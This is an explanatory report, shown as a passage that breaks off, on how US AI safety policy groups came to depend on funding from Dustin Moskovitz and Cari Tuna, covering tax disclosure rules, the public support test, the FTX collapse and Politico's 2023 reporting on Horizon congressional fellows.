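# Dependence on a single philanthropic funder as a political vulnerability for AI safety groups

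## Who funds AI policy groups, and what US law makes public

AI safety groups are nonprofits that work on severe or catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence through research, policy work or advocacy. Most of the US groups that work on policy have received much of their money from one married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. These groups include think tanks, university centers, fellowship programs and lobbying organizations, but since 2023 critics on the left, on the right and in the AI industry have presented them as one billionaire's network. The donor has often drawn more attention than any of the groups' proposals.

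### The couple, the foundation and the grantmaker

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana, where he was chief executive until 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's official biography, *Dustin Moskovitz*. Tuna is a former Wall Street Journal reporter. They have given away more than $5 billion through their private foundation, Good Ventures, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Tuna by Stanford PACS, a university center that studies philanthropy.

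Good Ventures has no staff. Instead of hiring any, the couple partnered with GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities. The joint project grew into a grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has funded AI safety since 2015.

The organization that chooses a grantee is usually not the one that pays it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, staff at a limited liability company investigate a group and recommend a grant, which may be paid by Good Ventures, an account at an outside charity, or one of two affiliated nonprofits. The first nonprofit, Coefficient Giving Advisors, is a 501(c)(3) charity, which faces limits on lobbying and a ban on campaigning. The second, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, is a 501(c)(4) organization, which may lobby freely and do some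 campaigning. The payer runs its own checks before paying, but these rarely change the outcome. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, a guide for grantees, puts the approval rate for the grantmaker's recommendations at over 99%.

Tuna chairs the board of the company whose staff recommend the grants, and Moskovitz is one of its other three members. Both are also directors of Good Ventures, according to Grantable, which compiles data from foundations' tax filings. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* stated that in 2025 the couple still funded most of its grants and covered its operating costs. The grantmaker also directed over $200 million from other donors that year. The couple have formal authority, but Tuna told Stanford PACS that they rely on the judgment of specialist staff, and that for years she did not feel the urgency about AI that her colleagues did.

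### What an outsider can see

US tax law treats the payer and the recipient of a grant differently. A private foundation such as Good Ventures lists every grant it makes on its yearly return, Form 990-PF. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, must disclose that return to the public, according to its *Instructions for Form 990-PF*. The identities of a private foundation's own donors are also public, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*.

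Other nonprofits can keep their donors private. The IRS gives the rules in its *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), which cover the schedule where an organization reports its contributors.

| Type of organization | Must it report large donors' names to the IRS? | Can the public see the names? |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes | Yes |
| Public charity under 501(c)(3) | Yes | No |
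| 501(c)(4) group | No, but it must keep them and supply them on request | No |
| Political organization under section 527 | Yes | Yes, with narrow exceptions |

For a public charity, "large" generally means $5,000 or more in a year. The sizes of the gifts are public even where the donors' names are not, so a think tank's return may show that someone gave it $4 million without showing who.

A donor can also give through a donor-advised fund, which puts a sponsoring charity between the donor and the recipient. The donor gives money to the sponsor, takes the tax deduction at once, and later advises the sponsor where to send it. *Getting Donor-Advised Funds Regulation Right*, by the law professor Benjamin Leff (2026), explains that the sponsor owns the money and formally makes the grant but almost always follows the donor's advice. Donor-advised funds held $326 billion in 2023. Sponsors count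 as public charities, so they need not name their donors publicly. Some donors told researchers they value the anonymity because it spares them further appeals for money.

When a private foundation gives a think tank $4 million, the grant appears on a public form under the foundation's name. If a donor gives the same amount through a donor-advised fund, the public record identifies only the fund's sponsor. Coefficient Giving discloses more than the law requires. It pays some grants from its own donor-advised accounts at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust, but by default it publishes basic information about all its grants on its website, whichever body pays. Critics later used that database to draw network maps.

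On such maps, a donor who discloses everything will therefore look large next to donors who disclose nothing, even if the sums are similar. A list of grants alone also doesn't give the funder share, meaning the fraction of a group's money that comes from one donor. Calculating that requires the group's total income, preferably over several years, because a charity that uses accrual accounting may record a grant payable over three years almost entirely in the year of the award. The funder then looks dominant in that year and absent in the next two.

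The disclosure rules may change. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026) lists planned guidance on donor-advised funds and on nonprofit reporting, including reporting on fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity houses a project that has no tax exemption of its own. The House Ways and Means Committee took up a Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act and a Foreign Funding Transparency Act on July 22, 2026, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Highlights from the 2026 ABA Fall Tax Meeting* (2026). But the National Taxpayers Union Foundation's legal arm sued that month to stop the IRS from collecting donor information at all, according to Cohn's *Taxpayer group sues IRS over donor lists* (2026).

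### The public support test

US tax law uses a "public support test" to measure whether a charity depends on a few donors. In 1969 Congress, worried about charities controlled by their funders, put private foundations under stricter rules than public charities and used the test to tell most of them apart. Churches, schools and hospitals are public charities whatever the source of their money, so a policy center inside a university doesn't have to pass the test itself, but a freestanding think tank usually does.

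Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), the charity adds up its support for the current year and the four before it, and at least one-third of that total must be public support. Money from governments and other publicly supported charities generally counts in full. Money from any other donor, whether a person, a company or a private foundation, counts only up to 2% of the five-year total, and the IRS treats a husband and wife as one donor.

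Take a charity with $25 million of support over five years, of which $20 million came from one private foundation and $5 million from small donors, none of whom gave more than the cap:

- The cap is 2% of $25 million, or $0.5 million.
- The small donors' $5 million counts in full, and $0.5 million of the foundation's money counts.
- Public support is therefore $5.5 million out of $25 million, or 22%.

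That is below the one-third threshold but above 10%, the minimum for a fallback test. A charity in this range keeps its status if the "facts and circumstances" indicate that it is publicly supported. The IRS considers, for example, whether the charity continuously seeks money from the public and whether its board represents broad public interests.

By the same arithmetic, if everyone else's money counts in full, one capped donor can supply up to about 68.7% of the total before the charity's public support falls below one-third, and up to 92% before it falls below 10%. To reach one-third while keeping the foundation's $20 million, the charity in the example would need about $9.1 million from small donors instead of $5 million.

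A charity that fails both tests becomes a private foundation. This would hurt a policy group, because a private foundation may not spend money on lobbying and must disclose its contributors. But the rules leave time to adjust. A new charity does not have to pass either test in its first five tax years, so one that gained its status in 2023 would first have to pass in 2028. An established charity that meets the one-third test in one year keeps its status through the next. A charity may also leave an "unusual grant", a large and unexpected gift from a disinterested donor, out of the calculation, though a grant that the same foundation renews every two years would be hard to describe as unusual.

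The money's route matters more than any of these exceptions. If the $20 million in the example had come from a donor-advised fund, all of it would have counted, and public support would have been 100%. Coefficient Giving tells its grantees that grants from its two donor-advised accounts count as public support, unlike grants from Good Ventures or the Action Fund. Money that a donor has earmarked for a particular recipient is still subject to the 2% cap when it passes through a public charity, according to a guide to the test by Public Counsel (2025), a public-interest law firm. But a donor-advised fund's sponsor is legally free to ignore the donor's advice, and Leff reads current law as counting its grants in full as public support.

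Leff regards this as a loophole. In his example, Ben puts $1 million into a donor-advised fund, sets up a charity that he controls, and advises the fund to send the money there. On paper the charity has 100% public support, although Ben is its only real donor. The IRS proposed in 2017 to treat such money as the donor's own, but Leff was still urging regulators to close the loophole in 2026. He is concerned with charities run by their donors, not independent groups with one big supporter, but the formula treats both the same way. A high public support figure therefore doesn't prove that a group has many funders, and a figure of 22% doesn't show who sets the group's policy.

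### Political and financial dependence

Reliance on one donor creates a financial risk and a political risk, which people often confuse. The financial risk is that the donor leaves and the group shrinks or closes. This risk grows with the donor's share of the group's budget, and it exists even if no critic has heard of the group. The political risk is that opponents use the donor to discredit the group. This risk depends on the donor's reputation and on how easily an outsider can find the link, and it can affect even a group that gets only 5% of its budget from the donor.

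GiveWell limits support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures to 20% of its operating expenses, so it could probably survive if both withdrew. The cap addresses the financial risk, but critics can still point to the board ties that GiveWell discloses. Tuna sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on the board that Tuna chairs at Coefficient Giving. If a group received the same donor's money through an anonymous fund, the link would be harder to find, but the group would be just as reliant on the donor, and an opponent who uncovered the arrangement could also accuse it of secrecy.

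Critics draw much of their material from the donor's own reputation, so a group that takes no side in party politics can still be associated with its funder's side. InfluenceWatch, a reference site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, calls Coefficient Giving "left-of-center" and places it in Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's "grantmaking network". It also notes that the couple promised $20 million to Democratic causes in 2016, which made them the third-largest donor of that election cycle. The same profile acknowledges that recipients of the grants for science, global health and catastrophic risk tend to be nonpartisan.

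### The network argument

What turns a list of grants into a political charge is an inference, the network argument, which has three steps:

1. **Common funding.** Several groups take money from the same donor.
2. **Common control.** The donor therefore controls or coordinates what they do.
3. **Common message.** When the groups agree, their agreement counts as one voice, the donor's.

Public records let anyone check which groups share Good Ventures as a funder, but showing common control takes other evidence, such as board seats, conditions in a grant agreement or an instruction to take a position. Ordinary grant terms do give a funder some influence. Coefficient Giving asks grantees to raise significant changes in a funded program with its staff, who also follow progress by phone, and to return unspent money from restricted grants, which are tied to a particular project. This gives it some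 say over the work it funds, which is much less than control over a group's testimony to Congress. A critic can fairly reply that a group that gets 80% of its money from one funder doesn't need orders, since its staff can guess what would displease that funder. This argument is plausible for groups that get a very high share of their money from one funder but weak for large institutions with many sources of income, and the grant list doesn't settle the question in either case.

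Groups with the same funder can also share a message without the funder controlling what they say. A funder who thinks advanced AI is dangerous will tend to choose groups that already think so. A legislator who hears the same warning from ten such groups therefore has reason to count it as fewer than ten independent opinions, but this does not show whether the warning is correct.

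## 2015 to 2022: how one couple's money came to dominate the field

Moskovitz and Tuna's money came to dominate AI safety mainly because it arrived early, in a tiny field that few other rich donors wanted to fund. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University did almost all the work. Together they spent $1.75 million that year, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a survey of the groups' budgets. Most organizations in the field had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of helping others.

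### A grantmaker meant for several donors

In 2011 GiveWell started GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2017) explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that GiveWell serves donors of all sizes, while the new project aimed at "a few major philanthropists" and could back long shots. According to Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and Good Ventures renamed the project in 2014 because they wanted a name that people would not associate with only one of them.

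When the project left GiveWell in 2017, it became a company instead of a private foundation. The funders gave up a tax deduction on its running costs, but staff could work more freely on investments and on grants to 501(c)(4) groups. Karnofsky also left open the possibility of recommending political contributions, such as those to district attorney candidates who favored criminal justice reform.

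Other major philanthropists were slow to join. Tuna told the Associated Press that serving many donors had "always been a vision of mine", in an interview the Chronicle of Philanthropy published as *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025). But Open Philanthropy's "first major foray" into working with funders beyond Good Ventures came only in 2024, with a fund to fight lead poisoning, according to its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. Until then, the money it granted to AI groups came, in practice, from one couple.

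### Why it chose AI

Open Philanthropy looks for causes that are important, neglected, and tractable enough that extra money could achieve something. Its search for neglected causes did much to concentrate AI safety funding, because a funder that looks for problems other donors ignore will often start out as the main donor and remain so unless others follow.

Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that its staff found one large private gift when they first looked into AI. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, to pass on to researchers. About 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million. Open Philanthropy also helped fund the program.

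In 2016 Karnofsky made AI a priority and explained why in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*. He saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, which would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within 20 years. Musk had by then turned to OpenAI, a nonprofit lab at the time, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. Government funders seemed interested but heavily constrained.

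In 2016, Karnofsky thought that regulating AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, since it might slow useful systems or drive research abroad. He worried that people paid to discuss the misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract attention, which could lead to premature rules. He was open to funding policy analysts even if they argued against regulation for the foreseeable future. Critics later portrayed the couple's money as a campaign for AI regulation, but these views suggest that Open Philanthropy did not enter the field with a regulatory program, though its aims may have changed by 2023.

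Karnofsky also listed the risk that he and his colleagues were in an "echo chamber", with their closest advisers and the EA community reinforcing their views. They requested conversations with 35 AI researchers, making a particular effort to find skeptics, and 25 of those conversations took place. They met fewer strong skeptics than they expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been skeptical declined to talk.

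These conversations brought in outside opinions but left the decisions with the same people. Later that year, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that Open Philanthropy had designed its process to put major weight on the views of individual leaders and program officers. That is a reasonable way to make bold bets in a field with many funders, but when one funder supplies most of the money, it gives a handful of people a large say in which ideas get funded.

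### The first grants

The early grants went mostly to research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy funded a new center at the University of California, Berkeley, built around the research of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. It also recommended $500,000 for MIRI that year, despite strong reservations about the institute's research agenda.

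MIRI received a larger grant in 2017, of $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*. That is $1.25 million a year, or 71% of MIRI's 2016 budget of $1.75 million. *Timeline of AI safety* records that people who had grown rich from cryptocurrency also gave to MIRI in 2017, so Open Philanthropy's actual share of MIRI's funding was probably lower.

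The biggest early grant was $30 million over three years to OpenAI, announced in March 2017, which came with a board seat for Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it a role in the lab's approach to safety. It said that it often hesitated to provide too high a proportion of an organization's funding, but that OpenAI had plenty of other money, which was "less true of other grantees in this space to date". Open Philanthropy had therefore acknowledged its grantees' dependence more than six years before Politico reported on its influence in Washington.

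The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario and Daniela Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

Some people close to the field objected at once. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that the grant gave OpenAI an endorsement more than money, since taking it marked OpenAI as a legitimate safety project. Hoffman was objecting to a dominant funder's power to confer status, which matters more when a field has few other funders to disagree.

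Policy work in Washington came later. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made the founding grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

### How large was its share?

According to 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*, Open Philanthropy's giving across all causes grew from about $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (Karnofsky and Berger, 2022) reports that it passed $400 million in 2021. The couple could afford the increase because Moskovitz's fortune, which Forbes put at $8 billion in 2015, had grown about 2.6-fold by 2021.

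Its share of AI safety funding is harder to estimate. AI Impacts published totals for the field's early years but did not break them down by donor. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people interested in EA, estimated giving by cause in *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). Tyler Maule's *Historical EA funding data* tallies public grants for 2022. The last two sources cover "longtermist" causes, which concern humanity's long-run future and include AI and pandemics.

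| Period and source | Estimate | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2017, AI Impacts | Field total of $1.75 million, $3.3 million, $6.6 million and a forecast $10.5 million | Spending on work meant to reduce existential risk from superintelligent AI, including work inside companies | Near-term AI policy; related mainstream computer science |
| 2019, 80,000 Hours | $40 million for AI; Open Philanthropy gave about 62% of all EA money | Open Philanthropy's average for 2017 to 2019, plus guesses for other donors | Donors who do not give under the EA banner |
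| 2022 to August, Maule | Open Philanthropy gave about 30% of $139.5 million in longtermist grants | Grants on public record | Undocumented donors; grants not yet announced |

Dividing Open Philanthropy's grants by the AI Impacts totals would be a mistake. The OpenAI grant alone came to $10 million a year, almost as much as the forecast for the whole field in 2017, but the forecast covered only OpenAI's safety work, which amounted to roughly one researcher at the end of 2016.

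The 2019 figures allow a better estimate. 80,000 Hours estimated that longtermist causes and support for the EA movement received about $120 million a year, and guessed that $30 million of that came from donors other than Open Philanthropy. That leaves $90 million, or 75%, from Open Philanthropy. If AI had the same mix of donors, about $30 million of its $40 million came from one couple.

The weak point is the figure for other donors, a guess based on a rough tally of medium-sized donors the author knew about. If they really gave $60 million, Open Philanthropy's share drops to 60%. The average also includes the 2017 OpenAI grant, which could account for up to $10 million of the $40 million. The policy groups and research institutes that critics later wrote about therefore shared less than the headline figure.

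None of the three estimates covers 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a very large gift to the Future of Life Institute. Even with these gaps, a share of between 60% and 75% around 2019 seems reasonable for the longtermist causes as a group, though there is less evidence for AI alone.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the first real prospect of a second funder on the same scale. He pledged to give away his fortune through EA channels. 80,000 Hours estimated in July 2021 that donors had committed about $46 billion to EA causes. Good Ventures and FTX accounted for about $39 billion of that.

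The same article warned that FTX's value "could easily fall 80%" if the market crashed or a competitor displaced FTX. It advised smaller EA donors to hold investments that did not rise and fall with Facebook and FTX. People in the movement had noticed the concentration, but the article treated it as a portfolio risk and did not address what would happen to a grantee's reputation if a donor turned out to be a criminal.

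Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and spent quickly. Commenters on Maule's tally counted $97 million in early grants for longtermist causes and another $34 million for the EA movement. AI received $20 million of the longtermist money, in 76 grants. One grant of $5 million went to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant on top of language models, and another of $50,000 supported one person's safety research for six months.

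For a few months the field seemed to have two large funders. Of the $139.5 million in longtermist grants that Maule had recorded for 2022, FTX gave 70% and Open Philanthropy 30%. The effective number of funders, which is one divided by the sum of the squared funder shares, was therefore 1 ÷ (0.70² + 0.30²), or about 1.7. This measure equals 1 when a single donor gives everything and 2 when two donors give equally.

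One commenter calculated that FTX had given ten times as much to AI that year as Open Philanthropy. Maule replied that this was wrong because Open Philanthropy's grants database labeled some grants both "longtermism" and AI risk, but the downloaded file kept only one label. This left a single grant of more than $13 million out of the AI total. Other readers pointed out that Open Philanthropy announced its grants late. If sympathetic readers could make such a large error, a hostile reader could make it honestly too.

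FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the Future Fund shut down. Many grantees who had received money in the previous three months had to return it in the bankruptcy process, and a group that had already spent its grant would have to find the money elsewhere. Without FTX, Maule's figures give an effective number of funders of exactly 1. This exaggerates the dependence because the figures omit smaller donors, but the field had lost its only other funder of comparable size.

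### Back to one large funder

FTX's collapse cost EA causes several hundred million dollars a year in expected funding, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023). By mid-2023, some grantmakers had more promising AI safety proposals than they could pay for. Five new grantmaking bodies had appeared since January, but the four with known budgets had committed less than $10 million in total, and some of that came from existing donors. Open Philanthropy planned to give $700 million across all its causes in 2023.

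The largest alternative was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It gave about $18 million in 2022 and expected to give $30 million to $42 million in 2023. A single group could base its budget on these grants, but Tallinn could not have replaced Good Ventures as a funder of the whole field.

Some of the other funders were also tied to Open Philanthropy, so counting them as independent donors would have overstated the diversity of the field's funding. Open Philanthropy gave money to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, two of the best-known EA grantmaking funds, and its employees chaired both. In 2023 the two chairs resigned or planned to, and Open Philanthropy switched to matching other people's donations, up to $3.5 million for each fund.

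Groups that relied on Open Philanthropy could also end up depending on one person there. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* noted that in September 2023 Open Philanthropy had a single grantmaker, Ajeya Cotra, working primarily on technical AI safety. Open Philanthropy's AI teams had too few staff to evaluate every plausible grant, so a technical group might go unfunded because nobody had time to read its proposal, and it had few other places to apply.

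The reputational harm lasted longer than the legal claims on any particular grant. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) reports that the scandal had nearly discredited effective altruism and that the movement was still recovering in August 2026. Since the scandal, critics of AI safety groups have listed Bankman-Fried beside Moskovitz. The two men made their money separately, and Moskovitz had no part in the fraud, but they gave to the same causes through the same movement, so critics extended the association even to groups that had never received FTX money. Groups that had taken grants from both donors depended less on Good Ventures while the FTX money lasted, but afterward their funding records included a second donor whose name was much more damaging than Moskovitz's.

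## October 2023: the Politico report on congressional AI fellows

On October 13, 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, by Brendan Bordelon. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It also suggested that the money was steering Congress toward fears of human extinction and toward rules that would favor the biggest AI labs. The facts about who paid whom are solid, but the suggestion about influence rested mostly on what critics feared. Many later attacks on Open Philanthropy's grantees followed the same pattern, moving from a list of payments to a claim about control.

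### How the fellowship worked

The fellowship began as Open Philanthropy's own program. Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET, wanted to bring technical experts into policy jobs but had never run a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the project on a trial basis, Zwetsloot recalled in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first 15 fellows. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* also lists the grant. Later that year Zwetsloot and Joan Gass founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a 501(c)(3) charity, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). Horizon took over the program and began paying the fellows itself.

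Fellows first took about ten weeks of part-time training in how government works. They then approached possible hosts, and the program made introductions and coached them for interviews. Once a host accepted a fellow, the program paid the fellow for a year or two and the host assigned the work. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* page for the second cohort listed pay of $105,000 a year, or $70,000 for junior fellows at think tanks, plus $15,000 toward health care. A senator's office could therefore get a full-time specialist without spending from its own staff budget. According to the same page, fellows in Congress would research technology policy, brief members, draft legislation, prepare for hearings and build coalitions.

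Of the first 15 fellows, two worked in the Senate, ten joined think tanks and research centers such as Brookings and Carnegie, and three joined executive agencies.

### What Politico documented

Politico named six congressional offices that had taken Horizon fellows. Three belonged to Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators working most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. These offices were among the most useful in Congress for anyone who wanted to influence an AI bill. Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices.

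| Office | What Politico reported | The office's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich (Democrat) | An AI fellow, who attended the Senate's closed AI forum in September 2023 | The fellow always works under senior staff, and the senator decides policy |
| Sen. Mike Rounds (Republican) | An AI fellow, who attended the same forum | None |
| Sen. Todd Young (Republican) | A biosecurity fellow | The fellow has limited involvement in AI policy |
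| Sen. Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | An AI fellow who came straight from OpenAI | The senator makes his own decisions; no answer on whether the fellow worked on AI licensing |
| House Science Committee | An AI fellow | The fellow works under the direction of policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | An AI fellow, whom the committee later hired | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research |

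Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at CSET and the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that Politico later wrote about again.

The report also described Open Philanthropy's financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016, a year before Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Asana and OpenAI shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior program officer for AI governance, sat on Anthropic's four-person board, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

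Moskovitz told Politico that any return on the Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that the money given to OpenAI was a grant for safety work that came with no equity. The personal ties were close enough to justify a reporter's questions about motive, but they don't show that a fellow in Heinrich's office was working for a lab.

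### What the critics feared

The most prominent critics in the report were AI researchers who wanted Congress to regulate the industry more, but with different priorities. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, worried that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from the harms of existing systems, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the extinction concern "speculative science fiction".

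Their objection holds only if attention is scarce. Venkatasubramanian said people in the field felt they had "one shot" before Congress lost interest in AI, so whoever set the agenda first would win. A RAND spokesperson answered that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Analysts can, but Congress passes few technology laws, so the worry was reasonable.

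Politico had little evidence that the fellows themselves had set the agenda. It had photographs of two fellows at the Senate forum and Open Philanthropy's statement that fellows would help draft legislation, but it identified no passage in a bill that a fellow had written and no instruction from Open Philanthropy to a fellow. The closest it came to a direct link was in Blumenthal's office. Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a government license to work on advanced AI, and Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the Horizon fellow was helping with the plan. The fellow may have been, but the refusal to answer isn't evidence either way.

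Raji also thought licensing would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other large companies, since only they could afford to comply. Levine argued instead that rules for the most advanced models would burden companies that already had vast resources, but not start-ups that built less dangerous systems.

Which of them is right depends largely on which models would need a license. If only the largest do, most start-ups never have to apply, but the few that hope to catch up with the leaders face a cost that the leaders can easily afford. The labs disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had written in June 2023 that it "looks like picking winners". So at least one senior figure at Anthropic didn't want licensing, even if Open Philanthropy was promoting it as a favor to both labs.

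### Did the program select for belief?

Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became a separate organization. These denials are hard to reconcile with the program's own documents. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the 2021 call for the first cohort, listed three main selection criteria besides seniority. The first was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities".

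Politico found softer wording in a document from August 2022, which said the program would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included this language. Open Philanthropy's page for the second cohort said a placement could be renewed only if Open Philanthropy, the fellow and the host all agreed.

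The best evidence for the critics' case is that Horizon's first cohort came from applicants who knew that the funder wanted people who shared its priorities. Zwetsloot said that he had run the project independently from the start, and he may have described Horizon's practice in 2023 accurately.

Even so, some fellows worked on issues other than catastrophic risk. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that some were auditing AI tools for equity, which was close to the concerns Raji had raised, and that others studied technology infrastructure in Africa or biotechnology research in Russia. One had helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' free COVID-19 test and mask program.

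### What the rules allow

Politico cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets nonprofits pay fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. Nobody in its report named a rule that Horizon had broken, but the critics wanted stricter rules.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft legislation that could benefit their backers. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. The use of Horizon as an intermediary looked to him like an attempt to hide where the money came from.

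Stretton's standard would cover many other programs, as Politico's follow-up showed. In December, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported on six new AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35% of the money. A former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI had suggested the program and helped raise the funds. Two of the six fellows worked for Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows. Horizon itself had given AAAS $150,000 to help start the program, which gave critics another way to connect Horizon to industry money.

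TechCongress, a fellowship started in 2015, had gone further to avoid such conflicts. It had stopped taking corporate money, and its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that an applicant who wanted to work only on AI was a "red flag". Horizon recruited people for that specialism, with money from a funder that had strong views on AI.

Critics and supporters of the fellowships agreed that Congress did not have enough expertise. It had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and staff budgets had tightened since. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, thought philanthropy had to step in. But he saw a drawback even without any conflict of interest, because most fellows leave after a year or two and take what they have learned with them.

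### How the wording changed

Fortune picked up the story within four days. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Politico had quoted Venkatasubramanian calling the links "kind of hidden", but Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's public website. Lazzaro then discussed the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent on federal lobbying in 2022, which made the philanthropist's fellowship look like part of the tech industry's lobbying.

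Conservative outlets made the story partisan. Politico had used "billionaire-backed" in its headline; the Daily Caller News Foundation opened with "left-wing billionaire-backed" and added that Moskovitz and Tuna gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. Politico had written that the fellows had close ties to a network that was pressing Washington to focus on long-term risks, but the Daily Caller News Foundation wrote that the fellows themselves were in their jobs to shift policy toward existential risk.

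The New American, a conservative magazine, misreported Open Philanthropy's $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, as $5.2 billion. It also overstated Raji's criticism. Raji had worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could help lock in the big companies' advantages, but the magazine said Raji contended that Open Philanthropy was pushing for licensing because licensing would lock them in. The article ended by comparing the grantmaker's approach to an "authoritarian playbook" of using fear to justify more government control. Raji and Venkatasubramanian had wanted Congress to regulate AI's present harms, but the magazine used their criticism to argue against regulation.

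None of the three outlets added evidence about what the fellows had actually done in their jobs.

### Horizon after the report

Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Seven weeks later he told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had provided launch grants and that Horizon now had to raise money from a wide range of sources. Its other supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. He said Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. That policy would exclude a donor who wanted votes for a particular bill, but not one who simply expected well-informed staff to take AI risk seriously.

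Tax filings give a range for Horizon's dependence. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024:

- Good Ventures gave $11.8 million and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund $100,000, which together make 40% of the total.
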